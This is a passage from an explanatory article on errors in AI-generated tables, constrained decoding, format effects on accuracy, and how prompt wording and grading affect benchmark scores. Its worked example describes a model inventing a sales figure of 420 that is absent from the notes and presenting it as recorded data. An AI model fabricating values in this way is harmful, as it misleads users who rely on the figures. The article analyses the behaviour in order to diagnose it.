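| Market | 380 | 420 |
| Harbour | 410 | 560 |
```

The reply has five faults:

| Fault | Classification | Check that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe characters appear instead of a grid | Display fault | Paste the reply into a program that displays Markdown tables |
| May comes first, but the user wanted the latest month first | Unstated preference | Reread the request for any mention of order |
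| North and Harbour have each other's May figures | Copying slip | Compare every cell with the notes |
| There is no manager column | Instruction not followed | Reread the request, which asks for managers |
| Market has a June figure of 420 | Fabrication | Look for that figure in the notes |

Markdown is a simple way of formatting text. In a Markdown table, pipes separate the cells and a line of dashes follows the header. If the same text shows up as a table in another program, the model wrote a valid table and the chatbot's software failed to display it.

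The column order is the only fault that comes from the user, and it is barely an error. Tables normally list months in chronological order, so a colleague would probably have chosen the same order without asking.

Comparing the cells with the notes shows which figures the model swapped, but not why. Repeating the request in new conversations helps find the cause. If most attempts copy the figures correctly, the error is recoverable. If the model copies the figures correctly for three shops but keeps failing on 300, the failure is probably a capability gap.

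The invented 420 is easy to miss because the other two shops each sold 40 more units in June than in May. It would be a reasonable estimate if labelled as one, but the table presents it as recorded sales. To check whether the model can read the notes, the user can add a real June figure for Market and ask again.

Calling the whole reply "user error" or "a hallucination" would misdescribe at least three of the five faults.

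### Why tables are hard to write

A model writes a table as one sequence of tokens. When it reaches Harbour's May cell, it has to work out from the preceding text that this is the second cell of the row and that the second column is May, then find the matching figure in the notes. Both 410 and 520 are May sales, so the format doesn't rule out the wrong one.

Early choices also constrain later ones. Once the model has written a header without a column for managers, it can't go back and add one, and each new row will probably follow the header. Because North's row ends in a number, the model is probably more likely to end Market's row with a number than to leave a blank there.

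Lining up columns with spaces is harder still, because the model has to set each column's width before it writes the rows below. If "North" is above "Harbour", which is two letters longer, the model must add two extra spaces after "North" before it gets to "Harbour". Programs that display Markdown align the columns themselves, so uneven spacing in the raw text is usually harmless.

*LLM driven Text-to-Table Generation through Sub-Tasks Guidance and Iterative Refinement* (2025) reports wrong or empty cells, rows of different lengths and varying numbers of columns. Smaller models have more trouble with the structure.

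The output format can matter too. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, had three models reconstruct real tables from written descriptions. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity to the originals was highest in HTML (0.913) and lowest in Markdown (0.549). HTML puts a tag around every cell, which may help a model keep its place. But standard Markdown can't represent merged cells, which many real tables contain, and HTML's repetitive tags may have raised its score because the measure compares text. The result therefore doesn't show that HTML would help with a table of three shops and no merged cells.

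### What constrained decoding guarantees

Developers often want a table's contents in a form a program can read. A common choice is JSON, which attaches a label to each value, as in "june": 450. A schema lists the labels that must appear and the type of value each one can have.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how the company enforces a schema. Before the model picks each token, the software works out which tokens the schema allows and sets the probability of all the others to zero. This is constrained decoding. In a simplified form of the rule given by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, the new probability of token x is

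p_new(x) = p(x) × valid(x) / Σ_y p(y) × valid(y)

where p(x) is the model's original probability and valid(x) is 1 if the schema allows the token and 0 if it doesn't.

On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, training alone got a version of GPT-4o to 93% compliance, and constrained decoding raised this to 100%. According to OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, developers no longer need to worry that the model will omit a required label. A label may still be missing if the model refuses a request for safety reasons or its reply reaches a length limit.

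A schema with a required manager field would therefore have prevented the missing column but not the swapped figures, because 410 and 520 are both valid numbers. OpenAI warned in 2024 that values could still be wrong in output that follows a schema.

A badly designed schema can cause a fabrication. Suppose that when the model reaches Market's June figure, it gives a 50% probability to 420, 30% to null (JSON's marker for an empty value) and 20% to "unknown". If the schema allows only numbers, the probability of 420 rises to 100%. If the schema also allows null, 420 gets 62.5% and null gets 37.5%. The numbers-only schema leaves the model no way to report that the figure is missing, so the developer who wrote it is largely to blame. OpenAI's example for extracting tasks from meeting notes avoids this problem by allowing null for a missing owner or due date.

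### Do strict formats make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that required formats can lower accuracy. It tested five models, all now very old, on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in ordinary text and 74.7% when told to reply in JSON, but only 49.3% when the prompt also specified a schema. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87.0% to 23.4% when the team added a schema, while Gemini 1.5 Flash barely changed. About 60% of Haiku's JSON replies to these problems were unreadable as JSON, so its drop may have come more from broken formatting than from bad maths.

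The order of the fields also mattered. In one task, models had to join the last letters of several words. When GPT-3.5 Turbo used JSON mode, which enforces valid JSON but no particular schema, it always put the answer before the reason and so couldn't use its reasoning. In one of OpenAI's examples of a better schema, the question is whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, and the reasoning steps come before the answer.

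On classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as ordinary text or better. Tam and colleagues suggest that it helped by limiting the possible answers.

In *Say What You Mean*, a rebuttal from a company that sells software for structured output, Kurt pointed out that the prompts for JSON and ordinary text were quite different. One JSON prompt included the instruction to "use the tool" but no description of a tool or mention of JSON. Kurt recommends asking whether a reasonably well-informed human could answer correctly from the prompt, which is essentially the human-reader test for user error.

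After rewriting the prompts, Kurt got slightly better results with structured output from Llama 3 8B:

| Task | Ordinary text | Structured output |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt compared the original study to writing terrible code in a fast programming language and concluding that the language is slow, when the result would reflect "the skills of the author". This is the "skill issue" argument aimed at researchers, and it has good support here, since no human could have guessed the required format from that prompt. But Kurt reran only one model, and the improvement on last letters was about six of 150 questions, so these results are better evidence that a strict format needn't hurt than that it helps.

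Later studies found that required formats do reduce accuracy, mostly in weaker models. Lee and colleagues tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX (a typesetting language). Across the six open models, average accuracy on reasoning tasks was 61.5% with no required format, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two.

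Asking three newer commercial models for a specific format barely lowered their scores, and raised some of them. However, enforcing XML on one of the models, GPT-5.4-nano, lowered its maths score by 59 points. Its output was sometimes valid XML with "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" as the answer.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B and only 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B. Which step reduces accuracy therefore seems to depend on the model.

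The difficulty of the task matters as well. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that JSON changed scores on easy maths problems by at most four points. On hard problems, Fan compared a short prompt with two long ones that asked for the same details, one in prose and one in JSON:

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
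| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The prose comparison shows that longer instructions explain only part of the loss. Much of Haiku's drop came from replies that reached the length limit, but GPT-4o-mini's drop remained even with a limit four times as long.

Lee and colleagues found no loss on maths for the same version of Haiku. The most likely explanation is that their formats were simple, while Fan's JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long and required many fields. Fan also found that GPT-4o-mini scored 51% in JSON mode without a schema but 34% with the long schema.

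Copying the shops' sales takes little reasoning, so a strict format probably wouldn't hurt accuracy much. The risk would be greater if a small model also had to calculate each shop's growth and fit every step into an elaborate schema. In that case it is safer to get the answer first and format it afterwards. The user isn't at fault for wanting JSON, since the request is clear and the format wouldn't make a competent person's arithmetic much worse.

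### Reading a table in different layouts

Users often paste in a finished table instead of notes. Kim, Kang and Jung also asked five models questions about 1,089 artificial tables in six formats. Average accuracy was between 80.8% and 81.3% for every format except LaTeX, which scored 77.7%. But the researchers kept only questions that two smaller models had answered correctly, which may have removed many cases where layout matters.

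HTML had a small advantage in other benchmarks. In *TableEval* (2025), three models scored about two points higher with HTML or LaTeX than with Markdown, mainly on questions about the table's structure, such as which cells are merged. In *TeleTables* (2026), which uses tables from telecommunications, HTML worked best for most models, but Llama models did slightly better with Markdown. The best layout may also depend on the question. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found that JSON helped models look up values but hurt calculations that had to follow the order of the rows.

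Using images instead of text made a larger difference. In *TeleTables*, one Qwen model scored 85.6% with HTML and 77.2% with images. In *T2R-bench* (2025), every model did much worse as the input tables grew. For a user who gets bad answers about a screenshot of a huge table, pasting the table as text and splitting it up are therefore better first steps than switching to HTML.

If a model handles a table correctly in HTML but fails on the same table in Markdown, the user usually hasn't left anything out. Tables with merged cells are an exception, because converting them to plain Markdown can remove information the model needs about which heading covers which columns.

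### Correct structure and wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from text into JSON. Nearly all the output matched the required schema, but the best model got 83.0% of the values exactly right on ordinary text. The best score was 67.2% on text extracted from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

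In one example, the source described someone as a "country music artist" and the model wrote "American country music artist". The reply passes every structural check because the phrase is still valid text with the added word. Similarly, an unsupported figure of 420 in a sales table passes because it is a valid number.

Small error rates add up across a table. If each value is right with probability q, and errors are independent, the chance that all n values are right is

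q^n

At 99% accuracy per cell, a nine-cell table has a 91% chance of being entirely correct, but a 100-cell table has only a 37% chance. In the benchmark, GPT-5.4 produced valid output 99.3% of the time and got 79.8% of the values right, but only 46.9% of its responses were perfect.

These scores probably exaggerate how often the models were wrong. An answer of "United States" scores zero if the answer key has "American", and correct values in a different order also count as errors. Many of the questions also require combining facts from two passages, which is harder than copying. The company that made the benchmark also tested its own model, which ranked sixth.

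*The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that enforcing a schema on small models made more of their output valid but shifted errors into replies with the right structure and the wrong answer. Software can retry when it detects broken JSON, but this doesn't necessarily help, because a wrong number that fits the schema won't trigger a retry.

Singh and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark of 22 models, LLMStructBench, in which prompting strategy mattered more than model size. But some output with a valid structure still contained wrong values.

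### Is a missing column a hallucination?

Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, would count the missing manager column as an "intent hallucination". This occurs when a model omits a requirement or responds to one that isn't in the request. The rest of the reply can be true.

They built a benchmark of 20,068 requests to provoke both kinds of error, and tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on samples of it. The errors were common, and more complicated requests produced more of them. To grade a reply, another model breaks the request into requirements and checks each one:

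score = 10 × (weight of satisfied requirements / total weight)

If the shop table had four equally important requirements (shop, manager, May and June), it would score 7.5 without the managers. The user's preferred column order wouldn't count, because it wasn't in the request. The definition sensibly separates instructions the model failed to follow from preferences the user didn't state.

The concept also helps people notice errors that ordinary fact-checking misses. Someone could verify every figure in a table without noticing that a column is missing.

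Calling an omission a hallucination uses the word too broadly. A missing column contains no statement that could be false, and the user can see the gap by comparing the headings with the request. The remedy also differs, since repeating the instruction might restore the column but looking up facts won't.

The paper's other main example fits the word "hallucination" much better. A user asks for a summary of an article but forgets to attach it, and the model summarizes an article it made up. The user made a mistake, but the summary is still a fabrication, which existing definitions already cover. Grouping it with omissions makes the word less informative about both.

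An example of omission in the paper also shows how hard these errors can be to classify. Asked for Spanish explorers who circumnavigated the globe, GPT-4o names Ferdinand Magellan and adds that he was born in Portugal but sailed for Spain. Hao and colleagues say that the model ignored the word "Spain" and that its answer is factually accurate. But the added detail suggests that the model applied the condition loosely rather than ignoring it. Magellan is also a poor answer for a different reason, because he died before his expedition got home.

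### Inventing a value that isn't there

Market's June figure is the most dangerous of the five faults because it looks exactly like real data. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested how often models invent a value that a document doesn't contain. They wrote 750 artificial documents about finance, law, medicine, news and technology, replaced one value in each with "[REDACTED]", and asked models for the missing value.

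To make sure that the models weren't just declining every question, the team put the missing value back into 259 of the documents and asked again. Across 14 models and 3,624 usable pairs of questions:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Declined or hedged when the value was missing | 96.6% |
| Gave the right value when it was present | 99.2% |
| Did both | 95.8% |

This is good evidence that current models can usually detect whether a short document contains a value. It also makes user error an unconvincing explanation for the invented sales figure, because the models in this test generally did not make up a value when one was missing.

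The shop table is probably a harder case. "[REDACTED]" clearly marks missing information, but the notes simply never mention Market's June sales. The test also asked for one value at a time, whereas a table has an empty cell to fill, surrounded by plausible numbers. A low rate of invention in the test therefore doesn't guarantee an equally low rate in tables.

The 96.6% figure is also less precise than it looks. It includes hedged replies, some of which may have offered a guess. But the program that classified the replies often labeled cautious ones as confident. In a sample of 560 replies from the wider study, it labeled about 14 percentage points fewer as cautious than human reviewers did, so the models may have invented values even less often than the table suggests.

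The same control works for the shops. If the model leaves Market's June cell blank when the notes have no figure and fills it in correctly when they do, it is handling the gap properly. If it writes 420 in the first case and the real figure in the second, it can read the notes but made up the missing number. Asking it to write "not reported" for missing figures is a sensible precaution, but a competent colleague would know without being told not to invent them.

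## What benchmark scores measure when prompts matter

Telling a model to write "not reported" when a figure is missing can change how often it invents one. An error rate therefore describes a model together with the prompts the testers gave it. Many benchmarks use a single prompt for each task, so their scores can't show how the model would perform with a different one.

### Three numbers from one test

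Let s(p) be a model's success rate on a task under prompt p, and w(p) the share of people who use that prompt. A test could report three different quantities:

| Quantity | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Success under the best prompt | max s(p) | What can the model do? |
| Success averaged over the prompts people use | Σ w(p) × s(p) | What do users get? |
| Success under the worst fair prompt | min s(p), over fair prompts | What can people rely on? |

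A prompt is fair if it passes the human-reader test. Suppose people use five prompts for the same task:

| Prompt | Success rate | Share of people who use it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 5% |
| B | 0.9 | 5% |
| C | 0.6 | 10% |
| D | 0.2 | 70% |
| E | 0 | 10% |

The best prompt gives 1.0 and the worst gives 0. The simple average is 0.54, but most people use prompt D, so what users actually get is

0.05 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.295

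The developer can truthfully say that the model can do this task, and users can truthfully say that it usually fails.

Blaming the prompt justifies only the best-prompt score of 1.0. Advising users to change prompts may still be useful, because their average would rise from 0.295 to 0.785 if everyone on prompt D switched to prompt B. Until they switch, the average remains 0.295. Blaming the prompt is a reason to change the worst-case score only if prompt E is unfair, for example because it leaves out something the answer depends on. Dropping E would raise that score to 0.2, which is still poor. E would still count in the users' average because people use it.

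The best and worst scores also depend on how many prompts the tester tries, since each new prompt can only raise the best or lower the worst. Luck tends to make the best score too high and the worst too low. Suppose 175 prompts all have a true success rate of 50% and a tester tries each on 100 questions. If the results are independent, the best prompt will score around 63% and the worst around 37%, even though the prompts are equally good.

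For this reason, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, advise developers to check a winning prompt on new questions. They also argue that the right score to use depends on its purpose. A developer who puts one fixed prompt around every user's input can search for the best prompt and consider only its score. A company presenting a new model should report its average score over many paraphrases. But this average gives every paraphrase equal weight, so in the example it would be 0.54, nearly twice what users get.

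For services that handle many kinds of request, they propose a combined score:

combined = best × (1 − (best − average))

In one rhyming task, Falcon 7B scored 0.74 on its best prompt, which tied for first place, but averaged only 0.17 across prompts. Its combined score would be 0.32.

### Early evidence that wording changes scores

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results change when a prompt's wording or layout changes but its meaning doesn't. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied changes a human reader would barely notice, such as a different separator after "Answer" or a label in capitals. They measured the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst layouts. With ten layouts for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

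Layout could also change which model scored higher. When either the 13B or the 70B version of LLaMA-2 led by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a different layout.

Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instructions themselves, in tests of 20 models on 39 tasks. For 25 of the tasks they used machine-written paraphrases, which they checked by hand. On 15 of those, they found a pair of paraphrases that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. Even quotation marks could matter a great deal, as these scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo show:

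| Question about two words | Words without quotation marks | Words in quotation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Which word has a greater number of letters? | 55% | 24% |
| Compare their length. Which one is longer? | 4% | 70% |

The 4% score is suspicious because someone guessing between two words would be right about half the time. The model may have answered in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. Mizrahi and colleagues found what looked like an error in the scoring program for another task in the same benchmark.

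### How much of the effect comes from grading

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring problems explain much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. It criticizes two common scoring methods. In rigid matching, a program looks for the expected answer in a particular form. One program gives "Fifty years" half marks if the answer key has "50 years". In likelihood scoring, a program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options and counts the most probable option as the model's answer, even if the model would have written something else.

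The team tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They graded the replies with the traditional method where they could, and again with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each one matched the official answer.

The choice of grader made a large difference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% under likelihood scoring, depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the AI judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and with some templates likelihood scoring apparently detected almost none of the model's ability to answer them.

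The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent across templates. The average correlation between them rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order with every template. But an AI judge isn't always necessary. On the MATH benchmark, where the traditional grader can recognize equivalent expressions, the rankings were equally consistent with either method.

This is strong evidence that the results of some earlier studies partly reflected their graders. It is weaker evidence that wording no longer matters, because all seven models were small or cheap and one of them also served as the judge. GPT-4o-mini did give similar results as a second judge on ARC-Challenge.

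An average score can also stay the same when individual answers change, for example if a new prompt corrects ten answers and spoils ten others. Hua and colleagues had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. On 73% of the questions, the answers under all 12 templates were either all right or all wrong. They present this as high agreement, but on the other 27%, whether the answer was right depended on the template. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the template made this difference on 48% of questions. The models always chose their most probable token, so sampling can't explain much of this variation.

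### What 2026 studies still find

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) included stronger models and changed the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways meant to keep the right answer the same. The table shows the drop, in points, from the original score to the lowest score for each kind of change.

| Model | Typos and other damaged words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
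|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases lowered scores by less than a point for every model in the table except GPT-5. This fits what Hua and colleagues found. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which changes to test. Typos lowered scores much more, and real users make many of them. Some loss may be reasonable when words are missing or run together, because people also find such text harder to read.

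Romanou and colleagues also report that changes to the prompt account for up to half of the variation in a model's results, which is easy to misread. For each question i, let q_i be the share of versions that the model answers correctly. Their brittleness score is then

brittleness = average of q_i(1 − q_i) / (average of q_i(1 − q_i) + variance of q_i)

Suppose a model always answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one right half the time, depending on the wording. The numerator is 0.0025 and the denominator is about 0.0050, so brittleness is about 50%, even though wording affects only one question in a hundred. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so the brittleness score includes any variation that repeating the same prompt would have produced. They acknowledge this and treat the score as an upper bound.

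Some narrower tasks show larger effects. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer yes or no on whether a patient's records supported a doctor's request. They tuned a prompt for accuracy, then reworded it three ways. The answer changed 8% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 25% for GPT-OSS-20B and 31% for Llama 4 Maverick.

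Tuning for stability as well cut Llama's rate to 4%, but its accuracy fell from 63% to 53%. A model that always answered no would never change its answer, so stability alone is worth little. Each test used only 50 examples, so the exact rates are uncertain.

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested ten open models on five classification and reasoning benchmarks. Moving the instruction within the prompt changed classification accuracy by tens of points.

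Comparing whole-benchmark scores can miss sensitivity altogether. Suppose one prompt gets the first five of ten questions right and another gets the last five right. Both score 50%, so the spread is zero, but every answer depends on the prompt. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured how common this is in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters:

share missed = 1 − (spread across the whole dataset / spread on individual questions)

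The average was 54%, so comparing the best and worst prompts overall would have missed more than half of the variation. Sadrieh also argues that likelihood scoring can hide sensitivity to the prompt, because the right option may stay slightly more probable than the others even when the text the model would write changes completely. Hua and colleagues found that likelihood scoring exaggerates this sensitivity. Both can be true, which is a good reason to grade the replies users would see.

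It is less clear why equivalent prompts lead to different answers. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared a model's internal states for two such prompts, h₀ and h₁. If the states are close together, then approximately

|change in the answer's log-probability| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the states grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The upper limit on the change in the answer is therefore large, but the actual change could still be small, and the approximation may fail at such a distance. The other models tested were also small, and some were as old as GPT-2.

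### Wrong answer keys and the false ceiling

Even a careful grader will mark answers wrongly if the key is wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for such faults in samples from 15 older benchmarks. One question describes 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, 28 cookies in all, and asks how many bags there are. The answer in the key was 2, the number of cookies in each bag. Another question mentions ten cattle stalls and then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls". This prompt is defective because it has no right answer, and whoever wrote the test is at fault.

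Such faults put a false ceiling on the score. If a share e of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that is always right scores

1 − e

If 5% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A model can score higher only by repeating some of the key's mistakes. One that repeats all of them and gets another 5% of the questions wrong also scores 95%.

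A few wrong answers in the answer key can account for most of the apparent errors on a simple test, though they hardly matter on a hard test where models score 40%. To find such mistakes, Vendrow and colleagues gave every question to several models and inspected any that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong keys, removed bad questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. On SVAMP, a set of elementary maths problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 on 300 questions to 4.3 on the 273 that remained. On GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, it fell from 10.1 to 5.2.

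Developers often retire a benchmark when scores level off at 90 to 95%, because they assume the remaining errors are noise. That assumption was largely true for SVAMP, but about half of the GSM8K errors were real model failures. In one problem Vendrow and colleagues wrote to investigate such errors, 67 classrooms of 66 students travel on buses with six seats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus.

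The method would miss a bad question if every model's answer happened to match the answer key. It also depends on strict judgment about which questions to remove, because removing a question as ambiguous discards any errors models made on it. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their error counts are out of date, but a faulty key affects new models' scores too.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families and found no level of difficulty at which the models were free of errors, even for easy questions. The newer models avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible but wrong answers. They handled different phrasings better, though unevenly.

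The platinum results partly qualify this. Many models made no errors on the simplest arithmetic sets, and more capable models were generally more reliable. But one of these sets has 150 questions, and a model with an error rate of about 2% could still answer them all correctly. Odd failures have also kept turning up since then, such as GPT-5.4's trouble with "waspbewwy".

### Does a failure on an old or cheap model count?

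People often respond to any such failure by saying the model was old or cheap. This is a good reply to claims about what language models can do. GPT-4o's mistake with 9.11 in 2024 is weak evidence about the 2026 models that get the question right.

Calling a model outdated is a poor response to claims about the answers users get, as long as people still use the model. Many people choose a cheap model or get one by default, and Husk reached an older model through a current product.

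It is unclear whether prompt sensitivity goes away as models improve. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models and found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions were less sensitive. However, they measured changes inside the model in which combinations of words influence an answer, and these can occur even when the answer stays the same. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured accuracy instead and found no reliable benefit from size. The correlation between model size and the spread in accuracy ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across benchmarks, so on some benchmarks larger models tended to be more sensitive.

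Stronger commercial models are not always less sensitive to prompt changes. In *Brittlebench*, Claude Opus 4.5 was steadier than most of the open models, but GPT-5 lost more points when prompts were paraphrased than Llama 3.1 8B did. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and it may be steadier with more. Asking Claude to reason step by step raised its accuracy but reduced its average loss from damaged words only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

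The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that prompt sensitivity has changed form. Newer models may not need carefully chosen examples, but they can still react to the requested output format, the available tools or how a conversation is divided into turns. An old result is therefore a reason to repeat the test on a current model, but it is a poor predictor of the new result.

### Do testers owe a model a careful prompt?

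How much care a prompt needs depends on what the tester wants to claim. Before concluding that a model can't do a task, a tester should try hard to find a prompt that works. That is why Kurt's complaint about the JSON experiments was fair.

A tester who wants to know what users get should collect ordinary prompts and leave the typos in. If the tester improves the prompts, the score will reflect performance that few users get. To support a claim about reliability, the tester needs a wide range of fair prompts and has to keep the ones that fail.

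The prompts that come with a benchmark don't clearly belong to any of these groups. In a small test of OpenAI models by Mizrahi and colleagues, the original instructions scored above the estimated average for paraphrases in 72.5% of cases, but at least one paraphrase usually scored higher. A published score can therefore be higher than a model would get with typical wording and still lower than it could get with the best wording.

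Sclar and colleagues found that a prompt layout that suits one model often doesn't suit another, so giving every model the same prompt can make a comparison unfair. Giving each model its own best prompt avoids this only if the tester searches equally hard for all of them. If a company spends weeks on the prompt for its own model and uses a standard one for its competitors, the difference in scores partly reflects that extra effort.

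Which prompt is best also depends on how the test scores "I don't know". *Know2Guess* (2026) mixes questions that a model should answer with ones it should decline. A compact structured prompt raised Llama 3 8B's rate of correctly declining to 73%, but lowered its accuracy on the questions it should answer from 41% to 37%. Someone who would be harmed by a wrong answer might still prefer the compact prompt, but someone who needs an answer every time might not.

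### What to record about a simple failure

Someone who reports that a model failed an easy question should record six things:

| Item | What to write down | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | The full text with its line breaks, any earlier messages, and the system prompt if known | Line breaks alone changed how often GPT-5's chat version solved an equation |
| Model and mode | The exact version, reasoning setting, tools, and whether it ran in an app or through the API | One product name can cover several models |
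| Number of runs | All attempts and how many succeeded | One reply can't show how often the model fails |
| Rewordings | Every wording tried, with its results | Leaving out the failures makes the best prompt look typical |
| Grader | Who or what marked the replies, the answer key, and which forms of the answer counted | Some apparent failures are scoring errors |
| Date | The day of the test | Companies change their products without renaming them |

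More runs narrow the uncertainty slowly. Even 20 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Repeating a prompt also can't replace testing reworded versions of it. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose 20 genes from the same data. Some models chose very similar lists each time the prompt was the same, but very different lists when its wording changed slightly.

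A complete record can be short. Here is an invented one:

> On December 5, 2026, Model X, version 2, was asked "Which number is larger, 9.11 or 9.9?" and gave the correct answer, 9.9, in 13 of 20 runs. The prompt was sent through the API on one line in a new conversation, with no system prompt, no tools, reasoning turned off and the default temperature. The model was also given ten rewordings of the question (attached), twice each, and answered correctly in 11 of 20 runs. All answers were graded by hand.

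These results look like guessing, since coin flips would get at least 13 of 20 right about 13% of the time. One person could have posted a screenshot of a wrong reply as proof that the model can't compare decimals, and another could have posted a screenshot of a right one and blamed the first person's failure on user error.
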